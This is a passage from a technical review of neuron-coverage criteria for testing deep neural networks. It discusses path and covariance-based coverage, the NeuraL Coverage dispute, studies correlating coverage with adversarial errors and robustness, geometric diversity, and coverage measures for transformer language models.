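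Sun and colleagues prove that a suite with full sign-sign coverage also has full neuron coverage at a threshold of zero. However, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) say in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that no theory guarantees that a stricter criterion finds more faults, and that the experiments so far are inconclusive.

### Paths, causes and combinations

In an ordinary program, a path is the sequence of statements that one input executes. A network has no such sequence, since every input passes through every layer. Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *NPC*, construct a substitute from the neurons that contributed most to a prediction:

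1. Start from the score of the predicted class and divide it among the neurons of the layer before, according to how much each contributed. Repeat this back to the input.
2. In each layer, keep the neurons with the largest positive contributions until together they exceed a chosen share of the score. The neurons kept in all the layers form the input's path.
3. Do this for all the training data, group similar paths within each class, and merge each group into one typical path.
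4. Compare the path of each test input with the typical paths of its predicted class, layer by layer. The similarity is the number of neurons in both paths divided by the number in either.

The similarity lies between 0 and 1, and Xie and colleagues divide this range into 200 intervals. *Structure-based path coverage* is the share of these intervals, across all typical paths and layers, that the suite reaches. With ten classes, four typical paths per class and five layers, there are 40,000 intervals. A second version measures how far the activations along the path are from those of the most similar training example.

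Xie and colleagues tested whether the paths matter by setting the neurons on them to zero. This changed 89% to 100% of the predictions, depending on the network and settings, while setting all the other neurons to zero changed at most 14%. But in their photograph classifier, a path contained between 41% and 99% of the neurons in an average layer, so it did little to identify a specific route through the network.

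Full path coverage may also be impossible, because it would require an image that the network labels as a cat even though its path shares almost no neurons with any typical cat path. The method needs access to the weights and an extra backward pass for every input. The tester must also choose the share of the score, the number of groups, a cut-off for merging paths and the number of intervals.

Kim and colleagues describe *causal coverage* as using statistical independence tests to capture causal relationships between neurons. Such tests need many inputs to be reliable, and the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of neurons. Two neurons can also be statistically dependent because they respond to the same feature of the image, without either affecting the other.

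Guo and colleagues describe two simpler ways to look at neurons together. DeepCT counts which combinations of active and inactive neurons occur within a layer. Pairs of neurons in a layer of 100 have 19,800 possible combinations. TensorFuzz groups inputs whose activations lie close together and counts the groups. The count depends heavily on the distance at which a new group begins. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, a distance that suited a network trained on small images was so short for photographs that every photograph started a new group, and it had to be increased a hundredfold.

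### NeuraL Coverage

Most of these measures turn activations into yes-or-no states or sections. *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (2018) argues that this throws away information, because activations are continuous, and proposes measuring distances from the training data instead. Yuan, Pang and Wang make the same objection in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2023), and add that neurons in a layer work together, so a criterion that treats them one by one misses much of what the layer does. For example, the activations of two neurons might rise and fall together on one test suite and move in opposite directions on another, yet both suites can reach exactly the same sections.

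Yuan and colleagues list eight requirements for a coverage criterion:

1. It describes the continuous output of a neuron precisely.
2. It reflects correlations between neurons.
3. It reflects how the outputs of a layer are distributed.
4. It takes account of the density of outputs, since rare behaviour lies in thinly filled regions.
5. It can use knowledge from the training data.
6. A computer can calculate it with matrix operations, which run fast on modern hardware.
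7. A new input requires only a small update, not a fresh calculation over all earlier inputs.
8. It has no settings for the tester to choose.

Their own criterion, NeuraL Coverage (NLC), is based on *covariance*. The covariance of two neurons is the average product of their deviations from their means:

$$\operatorname{cov}(a_i, a_j) = \mathbb{E}\big[(a_i - \mathbb{E}[a_i])(a_j - \mathbb{E}[a_j])\big]$$

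Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the test suite. The covariance is positive if the two neurons tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its *variance*, which measures how widely its activations spread. NLC adds up the absolute values of all covariances in a layer, divides by the square of the number of neurons $m_l$, and sums over the layers $l$:

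$$\mathrm{NLC} = \sum_{l} \frac{1}{m_l^2} \sum_{i=1}^{m_l} \sum_{j=1}^{m_l} \big|\operatorname{cov}(a_i, a_j)\big|$$

The calculation took 4.4 seconds for 10,000 small images on one large network, compared with 2.3 seconds for plain neuron coverage, 8.3 for multisection coverage and 431.5 for top-k patterns.

To compare NLC with older criteria, Yuan and colleagues built test suites that, in their view, differed in diversity. They made noisy copies of 100 test images to create two sets, one the size of the full test set and the other ten times that size. They argued that a good criterion should score the full test set highest and the smaller set of copies lowest. NLC did so for every image classifier and for a text classifier. For one network on small images, NLC was 1.03 for the full test set, 0.47 for the larger set of copies and 0.05 for the smaller one.

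Most older criteria gave the highest value to the larger set of copies. Yuan and colleagues concluded that these criteria respond to the number of inputs rather than their diversity, but that is only part of the explanation, because the noise made far more difference than the number of copies in the same network. Adding the test set to the training data raised multisection coverage with 100 sections by 8.5 percentage points. Adding the same number of noisy copies instead raised it by 27.0 points, and adding ten times as many raised it by 28.4.

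### The dispute over its design

Kim and colleagues argue that NLC is not a coverage criterion, because it lacks properties that testers assume such criteria have. One is *monotonicity*, which means that adding tests never lowers coverage. If suite $X$ is part of suite $Y$, a coverage measure $f$ must satisfy $f(X) \leq f(Y)$. Criteria that count neurons or sections always have this property.

The variance of a neuron's activations can fall when inputs are added to a test suite. If a neuron has activations of +10 and −10 on two inputs, the variance is 100. Adding two inputs with activations of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger suite still tests everything the smaller one did.

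Yuan and colleagues knew of this problem, so they update the value only when a new input would raise it. But this makes the result depend on the order of the inputs. If the inputs with +10 and −10 come first, the value reaches 100 and stays there, because the other two would lower it. If +5 and −5 come first, the value is 25, and adding the other two raises it to 62.5.

Kim and colleagues measured this effect by shuffling the test sets 20 times for three networks on two sets of images. The lowest value was up to 4.22% below the highest for small images and up to 10.42% below it for photographs, though typical differences between runs were smaller. Such variation could easily reverse the order of two suites with similar values, but not of two as far apart as 1.03 and 0.47.

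NLC also has no maximum, so a standard cannot require 100% NLC as it can require 100% statement coverage. Yuan and colleagues reply that coverage of networks is not comparable to coverage of code, and that developers should raise NLC as far as they can. They suggest that once NLC stops rising, the tests have probably explored nearly all the network's behaviour. Kim and colleagues find this too vague for deciding when to stop testing. They acknowledge that full coverage is often impractical for ordinary software too, but there a developer can at least aim for a reasonable percentage.

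Because NLC sums covariances, it also cannot distinguish between different relationships among neurons when the sums are equal. Kim and colleagues show this with two covariance matrices for three neurons. In one, neuron 1 is correlated with neuron 2, and neuron 2 with neuron 3. In the other, only neurons 1 and 3 are correlated, but the sum is the same.

NLC can even give a higher score to the less varied suite. Suppose two neurons have the activations (0, 0) on one input and (2, 2) on another. Both variances are 1 and the covariance is 1, so NLC for this layer is $4/4 = 1$. Adding inputs with (0, 2) and (2, 0) gives all four combinations of 0 and 2, but the covariance drops to 0 and NLC to $2/4 = 0.5$. Because the tool counts only increases in NLC, it would ignore both new combinations.

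Kim and colleagues suggest using the determinant of the covariance matrix instead, which measures the volume that the activations fill. In the example with two neurons, it rises from 0 to 1 when the new combinations are added. They admit that it takes longer to compute and does not solve the problems of order and monotonicity. The determinant is also always zero if a layer has at least as many neurons as the suite has inputs, or if even one neuron's activation never changes.

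Adding up the layers also creates an imbalance. In all the networks that Kim and colleagues examined, the last layer supplied over 89% of the total. NLC adjusts for the number of neurons in a layer but not for the size of their activations, and a layer with activations ten times as large has covariances a hundred times as large. Yuan and colleagues wanted to combine information from all layers, and the formula does not do that, though one could defend the result on the grounds that deep layers represent the most meaningful features. Kim and colleagues recommend reporting each layer separately, but one test suite may then score higher than another in some layers and lower in others.

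They also reject the rankings that Yuan and colleagues used as a standard. They argue that noisy copies of 100 images can be diverse for a network even if they look alike to a person. As evidence, they show that copies of 100 well-chosen images produce nearly the same average distribution of activations as the full test set. This is not a convincing test of diversity, because a set can match an average and still contain only 100 different pictures.

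Their objection to another ranking is stronger. Yuan and colleagues altered 1,000 test images with adversarial methods but stopped before the predictions changed. They expected these images to score lower than the full test set because the images caused no errors. Kim and colleagues reply that such images are useful tests because they lie close to the point where the prediction changes. In a small experiment with planted faults, the images did about as well as the full set. Kim and colleagues propose comparing criteria on real or planted faults, or on a series of test suites in which each contains the one before.

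The critics accept that thresholds distort continuous activations, call the eight requirements valuable, and see NLC's lack of settings as a real advantage. They do not object to the design of the experiment in which NLC guided a search for errors, and they agree that NLC can be useful for this purpose, apart from its lack of monotonicity. In that experiment, a program repeatedly altered images and kept those that raised coverage. With NLC as the guide, one network misclassified 8,716 of 10,000 altered small images, compared with 4,730 of 10,000 for random changes and 1,063 of 1,817 for plain neuron coverage. Since the last layer dominates NLC, much of this success may come from pushing the network's final outputs to unusual values rather than from exploring all its layers.

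## Does coverage track wrong predictions in image classifiers?

Coverage-guided searches have found thousands of wrong predictions, but that alone is weak evidence that coverage tracks them. According to Shenao Yan and colleagues, Li and colleagues argued in 2019 that the errors credited to high coverage more likely came from the adversarial search that produced the test inputs.

Later studies tried to separate the effect of coverage from that of the search. Some compared coverage with the share of wrong predictions in test suites of equal size. Others deliberately raised coverage while attacking a network, or retrained networks on inputs that had raised it. Most results were unfavorable to coverage, but several are weaker than the papers' summaries suggest. A few experiments found conditions in which coverage does track errors.

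### Suites of equal size

When Ma and colleagues added adversarial examples to a test set, coverage rose, but the set also doubled in size. In *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, Junjie Chen, Ming Yan and colleagues (2020) compared adding adversarial examples with adding the same number of ordinary images. For a classifier of small colour photographs, 5,000 test images reached 58.5% multisection coverage. Adding 5,000 adversarial examples raised this to 63.8%, while adding 5,000 ordinary images raised it to 64.5%. The group repeated the test with a digit classifier in a revised version of the study, *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective*. Coverage rose from 61.5% to 65.9% with adversarial examples and to 68.8% with ordinary digits. Increasing the size of the test set can therefore be enough to produce the kind of increase that Ma and colleagues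 reported.

Junjie Chen and colleagues then held the size of the test suites fixed. They used six image classifiers, two networks that steer a car from camera images and one that recognises spoken words. For each network and each way of generating adversarial examples, they drew 500 suites of 1,000 inputs, mixing ordinary and adversarial inputs in random proportions. They also drew 500 suites of ordinary inputs only. Suites of 100 and 500 inputs gave similar results.

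The table shows the Spearman correlation (Pearson's $r$ applied to ranks instead of values) between coverage and the share of inputs that each image classifier got wrong. In each cell, the first number is for suites that include adversarial examples from Carlini and Wagner's attack, and the second is for suites of ordinary images only. *Surprise coverage*, in the last column, is based on how far each input's activations lie from those on the training data. The range of these distances is divided into sections, and surprise coverage is the share of sections that contain at least one input from the suite.

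| Classifier and accuracy | Neuron coverage | Multisection coverage | Strong activation coverage | Surprise coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, digits, 98.7% | −0.10 / −0.07 | 0.27 / 0.07 | 0.38 / 0.02 | 0.91 / 0.12 |
| VGG-16, small photographs in 10 classes, 96.1% | −0.18 / −0.06 | 0.11 / −0.08 | 0.07 / −0.03 | 0.09 / −0.02 |
| ResNet-20, the same photographs, 91.5% | −0.25 / 0.01 | −0.49 / 0.03 | 0.14 / −0.03 | 0.68 / −0.05 |
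| ResNet-32, small photographs in 100 classes, 71.4% | 0.07 / −0.01 | −0.26 / −0.17 | −0.01 / 0.04 | −0.16 / −0.03 |
| VGG-19, large photographs, 64.7% | 0.20 / 0.18 | 0.06 / 0.19 | 0.05 / 0.16 | 0.17 / −0.07 |
| ResNet-50, large photographs, 68.3% | −0.25 / 0.03 | 0.66 / 0.08 | 0.50 / 0.09 | 0.02 / −0.21 |

None of the criteria that count neurons or sections tracks errors consistently. On the mixed suites for ResNet-50, multisection coverage had a coefficient of 0.66 and top-k neuron coverage had a coefficient of −0.90, so the two would rank the same suites in nearly opposite orders. Across the study's 29 combinations of network and attack, which include the steering and speech networks, multisection coverage had a coefficient of at least 0.4 with the share of adversarial inputs only once, and a negative coefficient 13 times. Strong activation coverage did best of the five neuron-based criteria,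 with five coefficients of at least 0.4 and three negative ones.

Coverage can even fall as errors increase. For one of the steering networks, the correlation between neuron coverage and wrong predictions was −0.86 on pictures with altered lighting, probably because fewer neurons activate strongly on such pictures.

For ordinary inputs, none of the 61 coefficients reached 0.4, and 45 were not statistically significant. Junjie Chen and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of natural errors. The digit classifier gets about 13 of 1,000 images wrong, and random suites differ from that by only about four errors, so there is little variation for coverage to correlate with. This explanation is weaker for the two classifiers of large photographs, which get about a third of their images wrong. With 500 suites, even a coefficient of 0.09 is statistically significant, so the experiment could have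 detected a weak link. The largest coefficient for these two networks on ordinary images was 0.19.

Surprise coverage did better, with a coefficient of at least 0.4 for five of the nine networks on mixed suites. But it depends heavily on the upper limit the tester sets for the range of distances. When the experimenters lowered that limit so the most surprising tenth of inputs fell outside it, the coefficient for the digit classifier under Carlini and Wagner's attack dropped from 0.91 to −0.21.

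### Raising coverage during an attack

Random suites differ only slightly in coverage, so they cannot show what happens when a tester raises it on purpose. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, did this by adding a coverage term to two standard attacks. The attacks search for a small change $\delta$ that makes the network $h$ misclassify an image $x$. With the extra term, the search based on Carlini and Wagner's attack becomes

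$$\min_{\delta}\;\; c \cdot L\big(h(x+\delta), y\big) + \lVert \delta \rVert + \omega \sum_{l} \mathrm{div}\big(a_l(x+\delta),\, U\big)$$

where $y$ is the right label. The first part pushes the prediction away from $y$, and the second keeps the change small. In the third, $a_l$ is the list of activations in layer $l$, and $\mathrm{div}$ measures how far they are from the uniform distribution $U$, in which all neurons are equally active. Reducing this distance spreads activity across the layer, so neurons that were silent begin to respond. The constant $\omega$ sets how much weight the search gives to this aim.

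Harel-Canada and colleagues started each suite from 100 images, with the classes equally represented. They generated 2,095 suites for eight networks: four digit classifiers, two classifiers of small photographs and two steering networks. With two attacks and four activation thresholds per network, there were 64 possible correlations between neuron coverage and the attack's success rate.

Of the 64 correlations, two were strongly positive (0.7 or more), 33 were negative and eight had no value. The full results show no consistent direction, although the paper's abstract concludes that higher coverage leads to fewer defects detected. The averages over the networks were between −0.08 and 0.10 for seven of the eight combinations of attack and threshold, and −0.38 for the eighth. For one photograph classifier, ResNet-56, five of the eight correlations were between 0.52 and 0.59, which moderately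 supports coverage. Two digit-recognition networks of the same type, with 5 and 10 hidden layers, had correlations of −0.23 and 0.76 under the same attack and threshold, so a tester would not know which result to expect from a new network.

The experiment also doesn't fully separate the effect of coverage from the effect of giving the search a second aim. The average success rate was 65% without the coverage term, 53% with a weight of 1 and 35% with a weight of 100,000. A search with two aims will usually do worse at the first, as DeepXplore did when Pei and colleagues switched on its coverage term. Some of the negative correlations may therefore come from having a second aim at all, and an unrelated aim might also have lowered the success rate.

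Harel-Canada and colleagues also tested whether the altered images still looked natural, using two scores from research on image generation. The *Inception Score* is high when a separate image network classifies each picture confidently and its predictions cover many classes. The *Fréchet Inception Distance* compares the features of the altered images with those of the originals, and lower is better. Both scores suit natural scenes, so they left out the digits. In their clearest negative result, only one of 64 correlations supported a strong positive link between coverage and naturalness, and 44 were in the opposite direction.

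The third test was whether the network's predictions remained evenly spread over the classes. The researchers measured this with Pielou's evenness, which ecologists use for the balance of species in a habitat:

$$J = \frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{S} p_i \ln p_i}{\ln S}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of predictions that fall in class $i$, and $S$ is the number of classes. The value is 1 if all classes are equally common and 0 if the network puts every image in the same class. Three of 64 correlations with coverage were strongly positive and 21 were negative. Some classes activate more neurons than others, so a search for coverage can push images towards those classes. A suite can then gain coverage while its outputs become less varied, but this is far from a general rule, since only a third of the correlations were negative. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the goal of test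 generation, but they do not call it useless.

Shenao Yan and colleagues compared DeepHunter, a coverage-guided tool, with *projected gradient descent* (PGD), an attack that ignores coverage. DeepHunter blurs, rotates, shifts and brightens images, and uses coverage to choose which altered images to alter further. PGD repeatedly changes every pixel by a small step in the direction that increases the loss, within a fixed limit. On eight classifiers, with 1,000 images each, DeepHunter caused errors in 62% to 94% of cases and PGD in 89% to 100%. DeepHunter caused more errors than PGD on only one network, by 94% to 89%.

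PGD's largest pixel changes were also 3 to 100 times smaller than DeepHunter's. This measure puts DeepHunter at a disadvantage because, as Shenao Yan and colleagues acknowledge, a slight rotation changes many pixels a lot but leaves the picture recognisable. The overall comparison shows that gradients are an efficient guide to errors, but it is weak evidence about coverage because the two tools make different kinds of changes.

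In a second, more direct test of coverage, the same group modified the gradient attack to limit the change in coverage during its search. The attack still succeeded almost every time on all eight networks. An attacker can therefore find many errors without producing activations that are new under these criteria.

### Saturation and unusual inputs

Coverage seemed to track errors in early experiments because of test suite size, but that does not explain why the link is so weak when size is fixed.

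Part of the reason is that, at a threshold of zero, coverage had little room to rise in four of the eight networks. The 100 starting images that Harel-Canada and colleagues used already covered about 95% or more of the neurons in those networks, and the coverage term raised coverage by less than 2% of its starting value on average.

But saturation cannot fully explain the results. At a threshold of 0.75, the same starting images covered only 0.2% to 4.3% of the neurons, which left ample room for growth. In the digit classifier with 10 hidden layers, the added term raised coverage by an average of 64% of its starting value. Yet across the networks, coverage's correlation with the attack's success at this threshold ranged from −0.36 to 0.57.

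Coverage also responds to any input that activates the network in a new way, whether or not the prediction is wrong. Suppose a suite has 1,000 images, of which 50 are unusual enough to raise coverage. The network misclassifies 10 of these 50 and 40 of the other 950, so it is almost five times as likely to be wrong on an unusual image. Even so, it classifies 40 of the 50 unusual images correctly, and 40 of its 50 errors are on images that add no coverage.

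Results for strong activation coverage fit this account. Junjie Chen and colleagues found that, for ResNet-20, this coverage had a correlation of 0.73 with wrong predictions when the adversarial examples came from the *fast gradient sign method*, which changes the image in one large step without minimizing the change. The correlation was 0.14 with Carlini and Wagner's attack, which keeps the change small. Both attacks cause errors, but the fast gradient sign method produces stranger images, which more often push neurons beyond the range seen in training.

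Top-k neuron patterns have the same problem. Shenao Yan and colleagues counted the patterns as they added adversarial examples to a test suite, then repeated the count with the unaltered originals of the same images. The two curves were almost identical and rose nearly in a straight line, so the measure reflected little more than the number of images.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues attribute the difficulty to an assumption from ordinary software testing that inputs running the same part of a program will either all fail or all pass. Under this assumption, one test per part is enough. Adversarial examples break the assumption for networks, because an image and a barely altered copy can activate nearly the same neurons and still receive different labels.

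### Coverage and the quality of the network

Tests should also help improve a network. In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) examined whether coverage correlates with *robustness*, meaning resistance to small changes in the input. They trained 25 networks, 14 on digits and 11 on small photographs. They then attacked each network in three ways and retrained it separately on the results of each attack, which made 100 networks in all. The study took more than 6,100 hours on graphics processors.

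They measured robustness in two ways. The *Lipschitz constant* is a limit on how much a network can magnify a change in its input. For a fully connected layer, they added up the absolute values of the weights leading into each neuron and took the largest sum. For a simple network, they then multiplied the layers' constants. The *CLEVER score* estimates a size below which no change to a given image can flip the prediction.

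Neuron coverage had no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant, and its correlations with the CLEVER score were weakly negative ($\tau$ between −0.16 and −0.29). The only positive correlation was a weak one between strong activation coverage and the CLEVER score on photographs.

This part of the study is less relevant to testing than its title suggests, because Dong and colleagues ran the same test set on every network trained on the same data. The differences in coverage therefore came from the networks, not the tests. A difference between a narrow network and a wide one may just reflect their design. The result shows that coverage is a poor way to choose the more robust of two networks, but it doesn't show whether a test suite with higher coverage is more thorough.

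Dong and colleagues also compared the gain in coverage from adding adversarial examples to the test set with the gain in robustness after retraining. The two gains were not positively correlated for any coverage measure, and for top-k neuron coverage on photographs the correlation was negative. The researchers suggest that retraining differs from fixing a bug because it can change all the weights and produce what is in effect a different network, rather than correcting one part and leaving the rest as it was.

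Shenao Yan and colleagues imitated a developer who keeps adding tests. They took a large pool of adversarial examples, picked the 250 that raised coverage most, added them to the training data and retrained. They did this ten times for each of eight networks. Coverage rose at every step, but robustness went up and down. Correlations between 12 measures of coverage and 11 measures related to robustness all lay between −0.4 and 0.4.

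A strong correlation was unlikely in this experiment because the networks it compared differed little in either coverage or training. The 2,500 added images were only 4% of the digit training set, and the original training data already gave full neuron coverage at thresholds of 0.1 and 0.3.

In a separate experiment, the same group retrained networks on images from coverage-guided testing and compared them with networks trained to resist PGD. The table gives the accuracy of three of the networks after retraining, with the change in percentage points in brackets.

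| Network | Retrained on | Ordinary images | Coverage-guided images | PGD images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1, digits | Coverage-guided images | 98.7% (+0.1) | 90.3% (+2.4) | 0% (0) |
| LeNet-1, digits | PGD images | 97.6% (−1.1) | 91.3% (+3.4) | 19.2% (+19.2) |
| ResNet-20, small photographs | Coverage-guided images | 75.4% (−16.4) | 60.5% (+1.4) | 0.1% (+0.1) |
| ResNet-20, small photographs | PGD images | 86.7% (−5.0) | 57.5% (−1.7) | 36.6% (+36.6) |
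| SADL-1, house numbers | Coverage-guided images | 94.0% (+4.3) | 83.0% (+6.9) | 0% (0) |
| SADL-1, house numbers | PGD images | 85.8% (−3.9) | 71.3% (−4.8) | 46.6% (+46.6) |

Each kind of retraining mainly improved accuracy on the kind of image it used, but for the three digit networks, training against PGD also improved accuracy on coverage-guided images, by 0.2 to 3.4 points. VGG-16's accuracy fell to 10% after coverage-guided retraining, no better than guessing among ten classes, because the training failed to converge.

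The house-number results favor coverage-guided testing more than the paper's conclusion implies. Retraining on these images raised accuracy on ordinary pictures by 1.7 to 4.3 points in all three networks, while training against PGD lowered it by 3.9 to 6.1 points. But extra training on rotated, blurred and brightened pictures often helps a classifier anyway. Crediting coverage with the gain would require a comparison with retraining on pictures that the same tool altered without using coverage.

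Yang and colleagues replicated this work with a larger network and higher-resolution images in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022). They confirmed that coverage-driven methods find fewer errors than gradient-based ones and improve robustness less. They also found that training against gradient attacks failed to repair the errors found by coverage-driven search, even when they restricted the coverage-driven tools to changes for which a derivative exists, the only kind gradient attacks can make. The tools' ability to rotate or blur an image therefore does not fully explain why the errors remain after retraining.

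One reason to use both gradient-based and coverage-driven search is that a network trained to resist gradient attacks may still make errors that a coverage-driven tool can find, even if the tool finds fewer errors overall.

### Where coverage does follow errors

The study most favourable to coverage is the revised version of the one with equal suite sizes. In it, Ming Yan and colleagues used ten networks, including a text classifier, and compared coverage with two new measures as well as the share of wrong predictions. The first was the number of classes in the suite. The second was the share of wrong predictions in suites limited to a tenth of the classes, which for a digit classifier means a single digit.

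Neuron-based measures, which count neurons or their sections, rose with the number of classes in a test suite. They tracked errors in suites limited to a few classes but not in suites that contained all of them. Surprise coverage tracked errors in both kinds of suite but had no clear positive correlation with the number of classes. Ming Yan and colleagues conclude that the two types of measure complement each other. They suggest using surprise coverage to steer a search towards errors, and neuron-based measures to keep the results varied or to guide a search that starts from images of only a few classes.

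Saturation is a plausible explanation for the result with few classes. If a suite contains all ten digits, a 7 that looks like a 1 activates neurons that the real 1s have already covered. In a suite of only 7s, the same image would increase coverage because the other 7s would not have activated those neurons.

This finding is more useful for generating tests than for judging them, since a finished test suite normally contains every class. The restricted suites were also added to the study only after the results of the first two comparisons were known, so the finding needs confirmation on other networks.

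That comparison did not include NeuraL Coverage (NLC). *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* tests NLC on nine networks, some of which generate images instead of classifying them, and concludes that it tracks both the diversity of a test suite and the suite's ability to reveal errors. The paper's best evidence is the search in which guidance by NLC led to almost twice as many errors as random changes. The researchers compared different ways of guiding the search within the same testing program, which largely answers the objection Li and colleagues raised against earlier tools.

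The evidence on diversity is more open to dispute because it depends on how Yuan and colleagues ranked the suites, and Kim and colleagues reject that ranking. Neither side has shown that its view is correct in general. NLC's agreement with the assumed ranking shows that NLC matches a reasonable human idea of variety, but not that it measures how thoroughly a suite tests a network. The number of classes in a suite would be a cruder standard, but everyone could agree on it. The number of distinct faults a suite exposes would be better still.

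*Evaluating the effectiveness of neuron coverage metrics* (2025) also reports mixed results. It uses *metamorphic testing*, which alters an input in a known way and checks whether the result changes or stays constant as expected. Some common coverage metrics correlated usefully with how comprehensive a test set was, but they were not robust enough in checks where their values should have stayed the same. A tester might therefore see coverage change for reasons unrelated to the quality of the tests.

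### Diversity of the images as a rival

If coverage works mainly as a rough measure of diversity, a tester could measure the diversity of the images directly. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested this idea on five networks and four sets of images, treating each cluster of similar wrong predictions as a separate fault. They compared coverage criteria with diversity measures that need no access to the tested network or its predictions.

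The most successful was *geometric diversity*. A ready-made image network, VGG-16, turns each picture into a list of features that describe such things as shapes and colours. After scaling every feature to run from 0 to 1, the method puts the lists into a matrix $V$ with one row per image and computes

$$G = \det\big(V V^{\mathsf T}\big)$$

This is the square of the volume that the rows span. For example, with only two features, images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) have perpendicular feature vectors, and $G = 1$. If the second image has features (0.8, 0.6) instead, its vector points in a direction closer to the first, and $G$ falls to $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$. If the two images are identical, $G = 0$.

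Aghababaeyan and colleagues also tried the standard deviation of the features and a measure based on file compression. The compression measure relies on similar data compressing well together, because the compressor can store their shared content just once.

Geometric diversity correlated positively with the number of faults a suite exposed and was faster to compute than the coverage criteria. In suites of natural images, coverage correlated with neither faults nor diversity. The lack of correlation with diversity seems to conflict with the finding of Ming Yan and colleagues that coverage rises with the number of classes, but coverage may respond to how many classes a suite contains and not to how varied the images are within each class.

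The comparison probably favours geometric diversity. Both this measure and the fault clusters use features extracted by a ready-made image network, so a suite whose images vary widely in those features is likely to include wrong predictions from many clusters, partly because of how the researchers defined a fault. Their retraining check suggests that the clusters correspond to something real in the tested network, but it does not remove this advantage. Counting faults with features from an unrelated source would make the comparison fairer.

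The measure's score is zero if the suite contains even one duplicate image, so the tester has to remove duplicates first. The score is also zero whenever there are more images than features, so for larger suites the tester must use a VGG-16 layer that supplies more features.

A more basic limit of geometric diversity is that it ignores the network being tested. Two classifiers tested on the same images get the same diversity score, even if one fails on a kind of picture that the other handles well. Geometric diversity can help a tester avoid a repetitive suite, but it cannot show where a particular network is weak. Aghababaeyan and colleagues studied only how diversity correlates with faults, and did not test whether selecting or generating images by diversity finds more of them.

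## Coverage in language models

Most of the evidence on coverage so far comes from image classifiers. Language models are usually much larger and often write text instead of choosing a label, so a tester must first decide what to count.

### Neurons and tokens in a transformer

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. In a *transformer*, the design behind nearly all current language models, these lists pass through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which updates each token's list using information from other tokens, and a feed-forward layer, which then processes each list separately.

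Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, count the outputs of both layers and the intermediate values inside the feed-forward layer as neurons, but not the values from which the model calculates attention.

Each neuron has a separate activation for every token. Ren and colleagues average these, much as DeepTest averages the responses of an image filter, so averaging over a long text can hide a strong response to a single token. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses only the activations at the last token of the query. In the models it studies, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's activations reflect the whole query. The two methods can give different coverage for the same texts and the same model.

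Multisection, boundary and strong activation coverage need the range of each neuron on the training data. Zhou and colleagues reject all three because running a large model on all its training data would take too long. They add that the internal states for 8,000 queries filled 5.2 terabytes. Running time is the real obstacle for these criteria, since a program only has to store the lowest and highest value of each neuron. Ren and colleagues do use them, on models they had fine-tuned for particular tasks with far less data.

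Criteria based on pairs of neurons require a lot of computation too. A layer of 4,000 neurons has about 8 million pairs, and NeuraL Coverage (NLC) computes a covariance for each. Sign-sign coverage also compares every pair of inputs, so Ren and colleagues leave it out. They calculate causal coverage in only three layers. Zhou and colleagues omit causal coverage because it takes hundreds of times as long as plain neuron coverage.

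### Errors compared with harmless noise

Ren and colleagues tested whether coverage responds to errors or just to new texts. Their models ranged from BERT, with 110 million weights, to Llama-2, with 7 billion. The tasks included sorting news by topic, judging the sentiment of reviews, translating and summarising.

For each classification task, they took 5,000 test texts that the model classified correctly, with the classes equally represented. They made two altered versions of this set. In one, attack software changed letters or words until the model's prediction changed. In the other, random noise changed letters or words without changing the prediction. Adding either version doubles the suite to 10,000 texts, so a difference in coverage between the two enlarged suites cannot come from their size.

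The table shows the increase in coverage, in percentage points. In each cell, the first number is for added noise and the second is for added errors. Encoder-only models such as BERT read a whole text at once, decoder-only models such as Llama-2 read it from left to right, and encoder-decoder models such as T5 combine the two designs.

| Criterion | Decoder-only | Encoder-only | Encoder-decoder |
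|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.5 | 0.4 / 0.9 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 1.4 / 1.4 |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 / 4.1 | 2.4 / 2.6 | 2.8 / 3.0 |
| Multisection coverage, 100 sections | 3.8 / 4.2 | 2.8 / 2.9 | 4.2 / 4.4 |
| Boundary coverage | 21.6 / 22.1 | 19.3 / 19.8 | 20.8 / 19.9 |
| Strong activation coverage | 21.8 / 22.6 | 19.4 / 20.1 | 20.6 / 20.9 |
| Causal coverage | 0.1 / 0.6 | 0.7 / 1.0 | 0.5 / 0.6 |

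Errors and noise raised coverage by almost the same amount in most cases. A tester who saw strong activation coverage rise by 20 points could not tell whether the new texts contained 5,000 errors or none.

Strong activation coverage may be mostly due to chance here, as with two of the digit classifiers in DeepGauge. If 5,000 texts similar to those in the suite set the ranges, chance alone would give about 50% coverage for the original texts and 67% after adding the copies with errors, which doubles the suite. The measured values were 45% to 50% and 62% to 70%. This calculation is rough because the altered copies are not independent texts and Ren and colleagues do not state clearly how many texts set the ranges.

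Plain neuron coverage has the opposite problem. The original texts already covered 100% of BERT's neurons at a threshold of 0.25 and 99.9% at 0.5, so noise and errors could add little or nothing. At 0.75, the original texts covered 83%, and texts with errors covered between 85% and 86%.

Ren and colleagues repeated the comparison on five random subsamples and tested whether errors added more coverage than noise. The difference was statistically significant in all three model types for neuron coverage at 0.75, multisection coverage with 100 sections, strong activation coverage and causal coverage. For multisection coverage with 50 sections, it was significant only in decoder-only models. For boundary coverage, it was significant in two of the three types. In encoder-decoder models, errors added less boundary coverage than noise, which is hard to reconcile with the reported p-value of 0.064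 for a test of whether they added more.

NLC showed no significant difference in any type of model. It is also not monotonic, and adding errors lowered its value, for example from 0.180 to between 0.162 and 0.177 in Llama-2. The version that counts only increases in value gave mixed results because it depends on the order of the texts.

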